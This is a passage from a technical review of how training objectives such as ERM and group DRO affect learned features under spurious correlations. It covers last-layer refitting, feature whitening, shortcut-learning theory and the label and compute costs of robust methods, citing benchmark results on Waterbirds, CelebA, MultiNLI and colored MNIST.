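|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 66.1% | 73.8% |
| BERT-Large | 70.6% | 76.6% |
| DeBERTa-Base | 80.4% | 82.3% |
| DeBERTa-Large | 81.2% | 84.8% |

After the refit, the best network was 11 points ahead of the worst, whereas group DRO's lead over ERM on this dataset was 0.7 points. Refit accuracy can also show that training has damaged the representation. On the satellite images of FMOW, it fell from 42% to 30% after training with MixUp, which blends pairs of images and had helped on Waterbirds and CelebA.

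Waterbirds is a less sensitive test of training objectives than CelebA or MultiNLI, because a pretrained network can do well on it without having trained on it. High accuracy is possible, since one large image network reached 97.2% after a refit, but pretraining leaves little for ERM or group DRO to add. Their tie on Waterbirds is therefore weaker evidence than their tie on CelebA and MultiNLI.

Small test groups also limit precision. With several hundred images in the smallest group, an accuracy near 91% has a standard error of about one point. Testing both networks on the same images cancels part of this error. The benchmarks could therefore have revealed a five-point improvement, but they can't rule out a one-point improvement.

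### What the balanced data adds

A refit usually gives the last layer both a second round of training and better-balanced data. Hill and colleagues separated these two changes in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. Earlier work had found that a refit could help even on held-out data as skewed as the training data, which suggested that retraining itself was useful.

Their original explanation was neural collapse, in which the features of all training examples in a class tend to converge on the class average. Majority groups dominate that average, so the last layer would suit them best. Held-out examples don't collapse, so refitting on them might find a max-margin classifier that works better for minority groups. The experiments didn't support this. On four benchmarks, the measure of collapse, which is zero when collapse is complete, stayed well above zero even after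 more than three times the usual amount of training. The refitted last layer was still far from the max-margin solution after ten times the usual number of steps.

The team then varied the balance directly through the group ratio, which is the number of minority examples divided by the number of majority examples. They set it separately for the training data and the refit data, at 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 or 1, and kept the amount of data in each stage constant. To make the comparison fair, they used both portions of the data to train the ERM networks that had no refit.

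The refit gave a significant gain only when its data were better balanced than the training data. Its worst-group accuracy was also close to that of a whole network trained with ERM when both used the same ratio, especially on CivilComments. The correlation between the two accuracies averaged 0.93 on Waterbirds and more than 0.99 on CivilComments. It was weaker on MultiNLI (0.80) and CelebA (0.74), where one of the five coefficients averaged was only 0.35.

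The pattern was similar on the unmodified benchmarks. When the refit data had the same balance as the training data and neither stage used class balancing, the refit either lowered worst-group accuracy or left it within a standard deviation of ERM's.

These results support the last-layer view. If skewed training had left the core feature out of the representation, no last layer could have matched a network trained on balanced data throughout. But the results also show that the refit adds information. Unlike skewed data, balanced data shows which features still predict the label once the correlation is gone. The 91% that ERM reaches on Waterbirds after a refit therefore depends on both ERM's features and the few hundred balanced images used in the refit.

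Both refits use the same images, so the comparison between ERM and group DRO is still fair. But equal accuracy only means that the features are equally useful to someone who has balanced data.

### Features that are easier to use

Someone without balanced data has to fit the last layer to skewed data, and then the scale of each feature matters as well as its content. To see this, take the earlier two-feature example, with its noisy core feature c and a spurious feature s that matches the label y 95% of the time. Multiply s by a scale k before it reaches the last layer, and add an ℓ2 penalty on the weights. If w_c is the weight on c and u is the effective weight on the original s, the last layer minimizes

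E[(y − w_c · c − u · s)²] + w_c² + u²/k².

The actual weight on the rescaled feature is u/k, so a large k makes it cheap to rely on s. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

3w_c + 0.9u = 1

0.9w_c + (1 + 1/k²)u = 0.9.

On balanced data, u is zero and w_c is 1/3 whatever the scale.

| Scale k | w_c, skewed data | u, skewed data | Minority accuracy, skewed data | Worst-group accuracy, balanced data |
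|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.02 | 82% | 84% |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 30% | 84% |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.78 | nearly 0% | 84% |

The three representations contain the same information and have the same refit accuracy. But when the last layer is fitted to skewed data, the first performs almost as well as it would with balanced data, while the third misclassifies nearly every minority example.

Holstege and colleagues showed that max-margin classifiers have the same preference. Let λ_j be the variance of the features along direction j, and let v_j be the classifier's weight on that direction after rescaling it to unit variance. In these terms, the sum of squared weights that the max-margin classifier minimizes is

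Σ_j v_j² / λ_j.

Weight on a high-variance direction adds little to this sum, so the classifier relies more on such directions. Whitening makes all the variances equal, which removes this effect.

To see how much this matters on real data, they trained networks on three benchmarks, froze the features, and fitted a new last layer to the skewed training data. They balanced the classes on the image datasets but never balanced the groups. Whitening the features first raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points on Waterbirds. It also helped on CelebA but made no significant difference on MultiNLI. Whitening used no new data or group labels, so the gains came entirely from making the existing information easier to use.

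Scaling each feature to unit variance is not enough, because the features remain correlated. On Waterbirds, this rescaling did about ten points worse than leaving the features alone. Whitening can also fall short, because high-variance directions are not necessarily spurious. On MultiNLI, whitening shifted the classifier toward lower-variance directions without improving worst-group accuracy.

Group DRO could do something similar during training, by shrinking the spurious directions or enlarging the core ones. This would improve the features, but a balanced refit could miss the improvement completely. Holstege and colleagues' experiments use networks trained with ERM, so they don't show whether group DRO changes these variances. To find out, one would only need to compute the variance along the core and spurious directions in networks trained with ERM and with group DRO.

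The closest evidence is indirect. When Deng and colleagues fitted a new last layer to skewed CelebA data, group DRO's features had almost no advantage. They should have had one if group DRO had made hair color much easier to use. In UrbanCars, however, group DRO seemed to rearrange the features, so its effect may depend on the dataset.

### How much of the spurious feature remains

A balanced refit also reveals little about how decodable the spurious feature is, because the new last layer can ignore a feature that no longer predicts the label. Izmailov and colleagues measured this separately by training linear classifiers on balanced data to predict the spurious feature instead of the label.

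Training on a spurious correlation doesn't always make the spurious feature more prominent in the representation. After ERM training on CelebA, gender was less decodable than before in many of the networks, even though it was correlated with hair color in the training data. Waterbirds and FMOW showed no consistent trend. On MultiNLI, negation words became more decodable in all four language networks. Worst-group accuracy in decoding them rose from 69.9% to 83.6% for BERT-Base, but only from 66.4% to 68.3% for DeBERTa-Large.

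These figures are for ERM only. The closest evidence for group DRO is Deng and colleagues' finding that gender stayed almost as decodable on CelebA.

Some other robust methods make the spurious feature more decodable. In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) trained BERT on MultiNLI, the similar dataset SNLI, and FEVER, where the task is to judge whether evidence supports a claim. One of the spurious features they studied was word overlap. If every word of the second sentence also appears in the first, networks tend to predict that the second follows from the first.

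They didn't test group DRO. Their methods start from a weak model that captures mainly the misleading cue, and use it to change how the main network trains. One of them, debiased focal loss, multiplies each example's loss by

(1 − p_b)^γ,

where p_b is the probability that the weak model gives to the correct answer. With γ = 2, an example has a weight of 0.01 if p_b is 0.9 and a weight of 0.64 if p_b is 0.2. The main network therefore learns mostly from examples that the cue gets wrong. This makes it a robust loss in the same broad sense as group DRO, although it needs no group labels.

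Mendelson and Belinkov then trained a linear classifier to detect the cue from the features. They measured compression, which is the number of bits needed to transmit the cue labels without the features divided by the number needed with them. Compression is higher when the classifier is accurate and when it needs few examples to become accurate, so it measures how easily a classifier can find the cue as well as whether it can.

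For word overlap on MultiNLI, compression was 1.9 before training on the task, 3.2 after ordinary training, and between 3.6 and 4.9 in the eight networks trained with debiasing methods. Accuracy on sentence pairs where overlap is misleading rose from 38.9% with ordinary training to between 53.2% and 75.3% with debiasing. So the debiased networks relied less on overlap in their predictions, even though overlap was easier to read from their features. Increasing γ from 1 to 4 in debiased focal loss raised compression further.

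The pattern has exceptions. On SNLI, two of the seven debiased networks had lower compression for word overlap than the ordinary network but still did better on the misleading pairs. Across methods, the more robust networks usually had higher compression, but for negation words on MultiNLI the correlation was slightly negative. These correlations are rough because each covers only six to eight networks.

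One possible explanation is that a network has to detect word overlap to correct for it. Whatever the reason, the study shows that predictions on minority examples can improve without reducing the spurious information in the representation. It also counts against a broad version of the last-layer view, in which robust losses never change the features much, because these features did change, and in the opposite direction from what many people would have expected.

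### When one feature responds to both cues

Reducing the weight on a spurious feature is simple if the representation separates it from the core feature. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, examined a medical dataset in which the two are partly mixed. The task is to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones. Nearly half of the benign images show a colored patch stuck to the patient's skin, while none of the original malignant images do. To balance the groups for the refit and the test, they pasted patches onto some of the malignant images.

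| Group | ERM | After the refit |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

The paper describes this as a rise in worst-group accuracy from 64.4% to 85.8%, but both figures are for the group that was worst under ERM. After the refit, benign lesions without a patch are the worst group, so worst-group accuracy by the usual definition is 77.7%.

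The refit set 96% of the last-layer weights to zero. Some of the features it kept responded only to the lesion, but others responded to both the lesion and the patch. One feature responded to the center of the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. The team located these responses with activation maps, which highlight the image regions that drive a feature. They caution that such maps may be inaccurate and that the findings may not extend to other datasets.

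The accuracies in the table are separate evidence that the patch still affects the network's predictions. After the refit, the network recognized 98.6% of malignant lesions with a patch but only 85.8% of those without one. All the patches on malignant images were pasted on, and the refitted layer may use the pasting as a sign of malignancy. If so, the balanced data introduced a new spurious cue while removing the old one.

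A linear classifier can sometimes cancel the spurious part of mixed features. If one feature is b + s and another is b − s, their sum is 2b. But the classifier has to find such combinations from a small balanced sample, and the ℓ1 penalty favors using few features. The mixed responses could therefore reflect a limitation of the refit or of the representation, as Le and colleagues acknowledge. They didn't examine group DRO's features, which might be more or less mixed than ERM's.

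### Information lost before the last layer

In many image networks, some of the mixing of core and spurious information happens just before the last layer. The final convolutional layer produces a grid of values for each feature, with one value per image region, and the network averages each grid into a single number. Chew and Wang (2026) argue in *Deep Attention Reweighting* that this averaging blends core and spurious information that was still separate in the grid.

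They tested this on Dominoes, a dataset that joins a picture of an object to a picture of a handwritten digit. The object determines the label and the digit is spurious. To measure how much each half matters, they replaced one half with the corresponding half of another image and recorded how much the network's output changed. The core share is the change caused by replacing the object, divided by the sum of the changes from replacing each half separately.

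With ERM, individual positions in the grid usually responded almost entirely to either the object or the digit. After averaging, many features responded to both. The core share of the final prediction was 69.9% with ERM and 81.6% after a balanced refit. It was 95.6% for a network trained on data without the correlation, so a substantial part of the digit's influence remained after the refit.

Chew and Wang's method, Deep Attention Reweighting, replaces the average with a weighted sum. If A_j(p) is the value of feature j at position p, the network passes

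Σ_p a_j(p) · A_j(p)

to the last layer. The weights a_j(p) depend on the image, so the network can emphasize the object wherever it appears. The method trains only these weights and the last layer on balanced data, leaving the rest of the network frozen. The core share on Dominoes rose to 95.2%.

Accuracy on minority groups improved on all six datasets they tested, although by less than the change in core share might suggest.

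| Dataset | Refit | Attention and refit |
|---|---|---|
| Dominoes | 75.6% | 79.0% |
| Spawrious | 94.6% | 98.6% |
| Waterbirds | 73.3% | 74.6% |
| Spuco-Animals | 63.2% | 67.1% |
| CelebA | 96.2% | 97.4% |
| UrbanCars | 87.1% | 89.7% |

(These figures are for minority groups together, not for the single worst group, and the networks had no pretraining. They aren't comparable with the earlier worst-group accuracies.)

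Attention seems to help mainly by separating regions of the image. It gave no clear advantage on colored digits, where the core and spurious features occupy the same pixels. The attention module is also more flexible than a linear classifier, which could account for some of the gain, but retraining the last convolutional layer together with the last layer helped less despite involving more parameters.

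Another way to recover lost information is to give the linear classifier features from every layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, used balanced data to select the most useful features from all layers of a ResNet-50, then trained a new classifier on them.

| Dataset | Last-layer features | Features from all layers |
|---|---|---|
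| CelebA | 86.0 ± 0.7 | 88.6 ± 0.5 |
| Waterbirds | 92.8 ± 0.4 | 90.9 ± 0.5 |
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | 67.3 ± 2.6 | 69.7 ± 1.8 |

The gain on HAM10000 is within the variation between runs. The gain on CelebA is larger than that variation, but Izmailov and colleagues reached 89.4% on CelebA using only last-layer features, so a better ordinary refit might have done as well. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy fell even though the method had more features to choose from, which again shows how hard it is to find the best classifier from limited balanced data. In the skin-lesion network, the one for which the paper gives a breakdown, most of the selected features came from the later layers. The evidence that much information is lost before the last layer is therefore weaker here than in Chew and Wang's experiments.

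Both studies applied their methods to networks trained with ERM. Group DRO might preserve more information in the grid or in the earlier layers, and an ordinary refit would miss any of it that didn't reach the last layer. Applying the attention method or the all-layer refit to a group DRO network would test this.

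## Whether the result holds without strong pretraining or under near-perfect correlation

Izmailov and colleagues compared ERM with group DRO only on pretrained networks. If pretraining had already supplied the core feature, both methods would start and finish with good features, and we could infer little from their tie about how either one learns. The benchmarks where the two tied also contain at least some minority examples. The training objective might matter much more for a network that starts from random weights or trains on data where the correlation almost never fails.

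### Features from pretraining alone

To measure how much pretraining contributes, Izmailov and colleagues took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and fitted a last layer to the balanced validation images, without training the network itself on Waterbirds. Its worst-group accuracy was 88.2%, compared with 92.9% when they first trained the whole network on Waterbirds with ERM. With ConvNext Large, a bigger and newer network pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, training on Waterbirds before fitting the last layer raised accuracy only from 94% to 94.3%. That version of ImageNet includes many of the Waterbirds species among its classes.

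The paper warns against using Waterbirds as the main measure of feature learning, especially with large-scale pretraining. The tie between ERM and group DRO on Waterbirds is therefore weak evidence that group DRO barely improves the representation.

The next table extends the test to two other datasets. All figures are worst-group accuracies after a balanced refit of models trained with ERM. The image results are for ResNet-50 and come from Kirichenko and colleagues, who measured 88.7% where the later team got 88.2%. The MultiNLI results are for BERT-Base and come from Izmailov and colleagues.

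| Dataset | Pretraining only | Training from random weights | Pretraining, then training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.7% | 53.9% | 92.9% |
| CelebA | 73.1% | 85.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 37.4% | 45.4% | 73.8% |

MultiNLI has three possible answers, so the 37.4% from pretraining alone is barely better than guessing. Training on the task added 36 points on MultiNLI and 15 on CelebA, yet after the refit group DRO led ERM by only 0.7 points on MultiNLI and 1.7 on CelebA. Pretraining can't have produced these small gaps just by supplying ready-made features, because much of what the refit used came from training on the task, and ERM learned it about as well as group DRO did.

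### Images unlike those in ImageNet

Izmailov and colleagues included satellite images (FMOW) and chest X-rays (CXR-14) because neither looks much like an ImageNet photograph, so a network has to learn more of its features from the data. On both datasets, training improved refit accuracy for every network they tested.

Neither dataset is a strong test of group DRO, though. Group DRO barely beat ERM on FMOW even before the refit, and the team never ran it on CXR-14, whose training images have no group labels.

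In another comparison, on domain generalization, Ye, Zou and Zhang (*Freeze then Train*, 2023) trained ImageNet-pretrained networks on three domains, then refitted the last layer on a fourth. Rosenfeld and colleagues had found that pretrained features alone were not reliably good enough for this kind of task, so further training presumably matters here too.

| Dataset | ERM, refit | Group DRO, refit |
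|---|---|---|
| PACS | 91.7% | 93.0% |
| Office-Home | 76.6% | 78.6% |
| VLCS | 83.3% | 83.5% |

These figures are averages over four choices of test domain. Group DRO was ahead on nine of the twelve test domains, tied on one and behind on two. Its average lead of 2.0 points on Office-Home is slightly larger than any that Izmailov and colleagues found. The paper doesn't report variation between runs for these figures, and its groups are whole domains instead of combinations of label and cue. Still, the results suggest that group DRO can improve the features slightly when the model has to learn more of them during training.

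### Starting from random weights

Pretraining may also help indirectly, by giving a network a starting point from which it can learn the core feature quickly. BERT-Base needed both pretraining and training to do well on MultiNLI. Without pretraining, its refit accuracy at classifying the relation between the sentences was only 45.4%. Yet a linear classifier could detect negation words, the misleading cue, from its representation with 94.9% worst-group accuracy, compared with 83.6% for the pretrained network.

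On CelebA, a ResNet-50 trained from random weights had a worst-group accuracy of 39.8% as trained and 85.0% after the refit. The core feature was therefore decodable without pretraining, and most of the error came from the last layer. On Waterbirds, the refit raised the worst-group accuracy of the same kind of network from 6.9% to 53.9%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. CelebA has 162,770 training images and Waterbirds has 4,795, which probably explains much of the difference. Izmailov and colleagues also found that networks trained from random weights did poorly on Waterbirds and FMOW but much less so on CelebA.

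All of these networks used ERM, so they show where group DRO would have room to improve the features, but not whether it would. CelebA seems to leave little room, since the network without pretraining was only 3.3 points behind the pretrained one. Waterbirds and MultiNLI leave plenty, but ERM's low scores there have two possible explanations. The correlation may have drawn the network away from the core feature, in which case a robust loss could help. Alternatively, a few thousand pictures may be too few to learn what birds look like, and a language network may need far more text than MultiNLI contains. Reweighting the same examples would do little to make up for either shortage of data. Training the same networks from random weights on equally large datasets without the correlation would help distinguish between these explanations.

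### Dominoes and colored digits

Kirichenko and colleagues ran experiments with this kind of control on their own versions of Dominoes. The top half of each image is a handwritten 0 or 1, which is the spurious feature. The bottom half determines the label and comes in three levels of difficulty:

- a handwritten 7 or 9, from the digit collection MNIST;
- a coat or a dress, from the clothing collection Fashion-MNIST;
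- a car or a truck, from the photograph collection CIFAR-10.

They trained a small ResNet-20 from random weights with ERM on images whose top half matched the label 95%, 99% or 100% of the time, then refitted the last layer on balanced data. For an upper bound, they trained and tested a network on images with the top half blacked out.

At 95% and 99% correlation, refit accuracy nearly matched the ceiling on all three datasets, even for cars and trucks. This is good evidence that the last-layer view doesn't depend on pretraining. The experiments didn't include group DRO, but if ERM's features are already close to the ceiling, neither group DRO nor any other objective can improve them much by this measure.

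At 100% correlation, worst-group accuracy before the refit was zero. Refit accuracy was still high for digits and clothes, but not for cars and trucks. However, some of the high scores are misleading. A network trained on the top digits alone, with its last layer then refitted on complete images, reached 92.5% on the 7s and 9s, 92.1% on the clothes and 61.4% on the vehicles. Features for telling 0 from 1 are apparently useful for other simple shapes.

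Compared with this baseline, the network trained at 100% correlation learned something about the core feature only in the all-digit version, where it reached about 99%. On clothes and vehicles, it did no better than features never trained on them. These two cases support Chen and colleagues' claim that ERM's features can be a bottleneck. Pretraining makes a large difference, since an ImageNet-pretrained network recognized birds on gray backgrounds with 94% accuracy even after training on Waterbirds with a perfect correlation.

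A version of colored MNIST covers the range between 95% and 100%. It has five classes, each a pair of digits, and each class has its own usual color. A small convolutional network, again trained from random weights, gave these worst-group accuracies:

| Images with the usual color | ERM, base | ERM, refit |
|---|---|---|
| No correlation | 94.5% | not reported |
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
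| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

If the 94.5% accuracy reached without a correlation is roughly the ceiling, better features could add about three points at 95% correlation, 14 points at 99.5% and 17 points at 100%.

At 100% correlation, group DRO can't gain any of this. The only groups left are the five classes, each in its usual color, and a network that identifies the color perfectly has almost no loss on any of them. Group DRO could shift weight between classes, but no training example favors shape over color.

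At 99.5% correlation, about 270 of the 54,000 training images break the correlation. They seem to have contributed little under ERM, since refit accuracy was only three points higher than with no such images. Group DRO could give them far more influence. They are spread over 20 combinations of class and color, about 13 images each, so equal group weights would make each one count roughly 800 times as much as a majority image. The network might then learn shapes, or it might memorize the 270 images. Of the cases tested, group DRO could help most in this one, but its effect on the features is also hardest to predict here.

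### How a shortcut delays the core feature

Theory gives some idea of what those extra weights could do. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) studied artificial data that let them control how hard each feature is to learn. Each input is a list of +1s and −1s. In one typical setup, the core feature is the product of ten of these numbers and the spurious feature is the product of four others. Such products are called parities, and longer ones are much harder for a network to learn.

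One experiment measured how long a two-layer network, trained with ERM on an endless supply of new examples, took to predict the core feature almost perfectly on balanced data. Simpler spurious features generally caused longer delays, but even one nearly as complex as the core feature slowed the network down. The strength of the correlation made little difference up to a threshold, beyond which training time rose sharply. Even a correlation that held for 99% of examples only delayed learning, and the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly. When data was limited, however, slower learning of the core feature was associated with worse final performance.

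A short calculation explains the delay. Let λ be the share of examples that break the correlation, and suppose one part of the network has already learned the spurious feature. Its average logistic loss is lowest when its margin is log((1 − λ)/λ) on majority examples and minus that on minority examples. The slope of the loss, which determines how hard an example pulls on the rest of the network, is then λ for a majority example and 1 − λ for a minority example. Averaged over the data, the pull toward the core feature is proportional to

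(1 − λ) · λ + λ · (1 − λ) = 2λ(1 − λ).

Without the shortcut, every example would start with a slope of 1/2. The shortcut therefore multiplies the pull by 4λ(1 − λ), which is 0.19 when 5% of examples break the correlation, 0.04 when 1% do and 0.004 when 0.1% do.

Qiu and colleagues did not analyze group DRO, but the same arithmetic applies to it. With half the total weight on majority examples and half on minority examples, the pull becomes

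½ · λ + ½ · (1 − λ) = ½,

exactly as strong as without the shortcut. Group DRO might go further for a while, because the minority examples have the higher loss and would get more than half the weight. In this model, then, a robust loss can speed up the learning of the core feature about fivefold at 5% and 25-fold at 1%.

This would change the features, but the advantage might not last. ERM catches up if it trains long enough on enough data. It may catch up quickly from a good starting point, which could be why ERM and group DRO perform equally well on pretrained networks. The calculation also assumes a constant supply of new minority examples, while training on a real dataset reuses the same few.

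*Just Train Twice* and similar methods, which have to infer the groups, assume that a network learns the spurious feature first, so that its early mistakes identify the minority examples. Qiu and colleagues found that this works for parity functions but fails for staircase functions, which networks learn in gradual steps. In the staircase case, the network learns both features at the same time, and its early mistakes overlap poorly with the true minority group. Giving those mistakes more weight did not raise worst-group accuracy. Group DRO avoids this problem because it uses known group labels.

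### When the core feature doesn't catch up

In the XOR model, where the label depends on whether two of d binary inputs are equal, LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that the delay can be long enough for training to fail within a realistic budget, roughly what a two-layer network would need to learn the XOR rule without the shortcut.

The theorem requires λ to shrink faster than 1/log d as the number of inputs, d, grows. At the end of the budget, accuracy is then at least 1 − d^(−C) on majority examples and at most d^(−C) on minority examples, for some constant C. When d is large, the network misclassifies nearly all minority examples. Both features grow exponentially at first, but the shortcut gets a large head start. Once it dominates the predictions, the core feature stays close to its small initial value.

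Such a network presumably contains little that a refit could use, although the paper doesn't analyze refitting. The theorem also doesn't cover longer training, and it describes what happens as d grows, so it can't provide a threshold for a real dataset such as Waterbirds, where λ is 5%.

If λ stays constant, the shortcut instead stops growing once its margin reaches about log((1 − λ)/λ), the same value as in Qiu and colleagues' calculation. In simulations with 100 inputs and a large enough λ, the network then also learned the XOR rule and eventually classified both groups correctly.

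The authors have no full proof of this, but they derived a formula for a simplified model with one neuron. If the core feature starts at strength w₀ and the shortcut has stopped growing at √γ, where γ = log((1 − λ)/λ), the core feature overtakes it after a time of about

log(√γ / w₀) / (2λ(1 − λ)γ),

measured as the number of steps times the learning rate. With w₀ = 0.01, this gives 18 when λ is 5%, 59 when it is 1% and 404 when it is 0.1%. Making minority examples ten times rarer, from 1% to 0.1%, means waiting about seven times as long.

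A robust loss could act before the shortcut takes over. Early in training, the shortcut's growth rate is nearly proportional to ½ − λ. Giving the groups equal total weight makes λ effectively ½, so this growth would almost disappear. LaBonte and Muthukumar similarly predict that discarding majority examples would slow the network's initial learning of the shortcut. Group DRO usually starts with equal group weights, so it should have this effect from the first step.

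This is a stronger reason to expect better features than anything in the benchmark results, but it is still a prediction about artificial data. It also depends on having enough minority examples for a reliable gradient. If each batch contains only two or three, giving them large weights mostly amplifies noise.

### When the core feature is noisy

So far the core feature has determined the label perfectly. Ye and colleagues studied what happens when it doesn't, for instance because some labels are wrong. They argue that ERM learns the core feature well only if that feature is less noisy than the spurious one.

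In their model, the label is y = c + ε, where c is the core feature and ε is noise with variance η_c². During training, the spurious feature is s = y + δ, where δ is noise with variance η_s². At test time, s is only the noise δ. The best predictor on the training data is

α · c + (1 − α) · s, with α = η_s² / (η_c² + η_s²),

so ERM puts more weight on whichever feature is less noisy.

A refit can't always undo this, because a network with few features may store only a mixture of c and s, which refitting can rescale but not separate. Suppose the network has a single feature and c has variance 1. If η_c² is 0.25 and η_s² is 1, then α is 0.8 and the network stores 0.8c + 0.2s. At test time this feature still explains 94% of the variation in c. If the two noise levels are swapped, the network stores 0.2c + 0.8s, which explains only 20%.

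Ye and colleagues proved that, in a two-layer linear network, a refit comes close to the best possible error when the core noise is much smaller than the spurious noise, but can have many times that error when the core noise is much larger. A network with enough capacity to keep the core and spurious features separate might not have this problem.

A test of the idea mislabeled some images in Waterbirds, where the background disagrees with the true label 5% of the time. With clean labels, ERM training raised the refit accuracy of an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 by 1.8 points. With 10% of labels wrong, the same training lowered it by 5.5 points.

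They also tested two robust losses that don't use group labels. One was *Just Train Twice*. The other, CVaR-DRO, minimizes the average loss over the fraction of examples with the highest losses. The table gives accuracy after the same refit for all methods. (The groups here are the two backgrounds, regardless of label, so the figures are higher than the usual worst-group accuracies.)

| Wrong labels | ERM | CVaR-DRO | *Just Train Twice* | Freeze then Train |
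|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.0% | 94.3% | 93.3% | 94.5% |
| 4% | 92.8% | 92.8% | 85.3% | 92.9% |
| 6% | 90.8% | 77.8% | 86.8% | 92.8% |
| 10% | 87.6% | 77.8% | 78.6% | 92.4% |

Training with either robust loss produced worse features than ERM when many labels were wrong. Mislabeled images have high losses, so these methods concentrate on them. CVaR-DRO's constant 77.8% accuracy equals the share of landbirds in the Waterbirds validation set, which suggests that its refitted classifier labeled every bird a landbird.

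Ye and colleagues did not run group DRO in this test, but it would probably have struggled too. They divided the wrong labels equally between majority and minority images. At 10% label noise, this mislabels nearly all the minority images, because they make up only 5% of the data. The images whose recorded label disagrees with their background are then nearly all mislabeled majority images, and these would make up group DRO's minority groups if it formed groups from the recorded labels. Less noise would do less harm, but any mislabeled majority image would still land in a minority group and get extra weight.

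The paper's own method, Freeze then Train, reserves a quarter of the representation for a compressed version of the pretrained features, freezes that part, and trains the rest with ERM. It lost only about two points as the noise rose to 10%. The compressed pretrained features alone scored higher, 93.1%, at that noise level. This fits the warning about Waterbirds and means the method would have little to preserve in a network that started from random weights.

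### The missing comparison

The largest gap in the evidence is that no published study seems to have trained networks from random weights with both ERM and group DRO and then given both the same balanced refit. The experiments without pretraining that include a refit use ERM, and the direct comparisons with group DRO mostly use pretrained networks or Waterbirds, as in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*. Delzer and Bender found an advantage for group DRO on small, heavily skewed datasets, but they started it from networks already trained with ERM and compared it with refitted ERM without refitting group DRO too.

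The missing experiment would take little compute. Colored MNIST at 99.5% correlation would be a good place to start, because the networks are small, the ERM results already exist, and better features could add up to about 14 points. Repeating the refit at several stages of training would also test the theory. If group DRO only speeds up learning of the core feature, its lead after the refit should be largest early in training and then shrink. If ERM runs out of useful minority examples before it learns the core feature, the lead should last. If group DRO mostly memorizes the 270 exceptions, there may be no lead.

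## When a robust loss is still worth using

Group DRO could still be worth using even if someone ran that experiment and found its features no better than ERM's. People want correct predictions, which depend on the last layer as well as the features. On CelebA, group DRO roughly doubled worst-group accuracy, and that gain is real whichever part of the network it came from.

The refit results affect how much effort a robust loss is worth. If most of the gain comes from the last layer, a method that corrects only that layer may achieve as much with less effort.

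### The cost in labels

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example. On Waterbirds, that is 4,795 training labels, plus 1,199 validation labels for tuning, or 5,994 in total. A balanced refit needs only the 1,199 validation labels, a fifth as many. On CelebA, group DRO needs 182,637 labels and the refit 19,867, about 11% as many.

The Waterbirds count overstates how much balanced data a refit would usually have, though, because the backgrounds in its validation set are evenly split, while held-out data usually has the same skew as the training data. A random sample of 1,199 images with the training proportions would contain only about 14 waterbirds on land, so a balanced subset would have 56 images instead of 532.

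Finding 133 waterbirds on land, as many as the real validation set has, would take about 11,400 new images. Someone who already knew the type of each bird could check the backgrounds of only about 2,640 waterbirds and 2,660 landbirds, but that is still 5,300 background labels, not far below group DRO's total.

The refit therefore needs far fewer labels only if balanced held-out data already exists, or if the dataset is so large that even a rare group has enough held-out examples. CelebA is large enough, since its validation set contains 182 blond men even though they make up less than 1% of it.

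### The cost in computing time

A single run of group DRO takes barely longer than a run of ERM. Tuning uses most of the compute because every new setting requires retraining the whole network. Izmailov and colleagues tried more than 18 settings on Waterbirds alone.

The refit needs only one full training run, with ERM. *HSFM* (Yazdan Parast, Islam and colleagues, 2026) gives times on Waterbirds of 4 minutes for the refit and 58 minutes for *Just Train Twice*, both on one GPU and excluding the initial ERM training. Anyone who already has a trained network can skip the ERM run too, and can quickly repeat the refit if another spurious feature is found.

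Shen, Lin and Wang (2026), in *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*, try to avoid group DRO's repeated runs by learning during training how strongly to penalize unequal group weights. Their method fits the last layer to the training data with group DRO, while adjusting the features and the penalty to lower the loss of the worst validation group. They tested it on data where examples within a group also differ between training and test. In their version of CelebA, for example, the blond men wear glasses only in the test set. Worst-group accuracy there was 77.0%, compared with 65.5% for a refit and 59.2% for ordinary group DRO. On CivilComments the figures were 57.9%, 40.8% and 34.8%.

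The comparison is uneven because the refit used only training data, while the new method also trained the features on validation data. According to the paper, existing methods already perform about equally when only the group sizes change, so it didn't test that case.

### Refits that need fewer group labels

Automatic feature reweighting removes group labels from the refit itself. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues introduced it in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (2023). (This is a different team from the one that studied parity functions.) The method sets aside part of the training data, trains a network on the rest with ERM, and then retrains only the last layer on the part set aside. Each of those examples gets a weight that depends on p, the probability that the ERM network assigns to the correct label:

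weight ∝ exp(−γ · p).

With γ = 5, an example with p = 0.1 counts about 55 times as much as one with p = 0.9. If the network relies on backgrounds, the examples with low p will mostly be birds on the wrong background, so the weights roughly balance the groups without group labels. The network must not have trained on these examples, because it would then have fitted the minority ones and would no longer get them wrong.

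The method still needs some group labels, because choosing γ requires measuring worst-group accuracy on a validation set. It also relies on most of the network's mistakes being on minority examples. Mislabeled examples also have a low p, so they would get large weights, as they do in *Just Train Twice*. But automatic feature reweighting freezes the features, so wrong labels could harm only the last layer.

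HSFM, the method of Yazdan Parast and colleagues, also learns from the network's mistakes, but it edits the feature vectors of a few training images (16 per class on Waterbirds) instead of reweighting existing examples. It chooses the edits so that a last layer trained on the edited vectors has a low loss on the validation images that are hardest for the current classifier. Its worst-group accuracy was 93.1% on Waterbirds and 89.2% on CelebA, compared with 92.3% and 88.3% for a balanced refit. The gap was wider on a version of MetaShift with only 81 validation images, where HSFM reached 77.2% and the refit 72.8%. This suggests that HSFM is most useful when there is too little held-out data for an ordinary refit.

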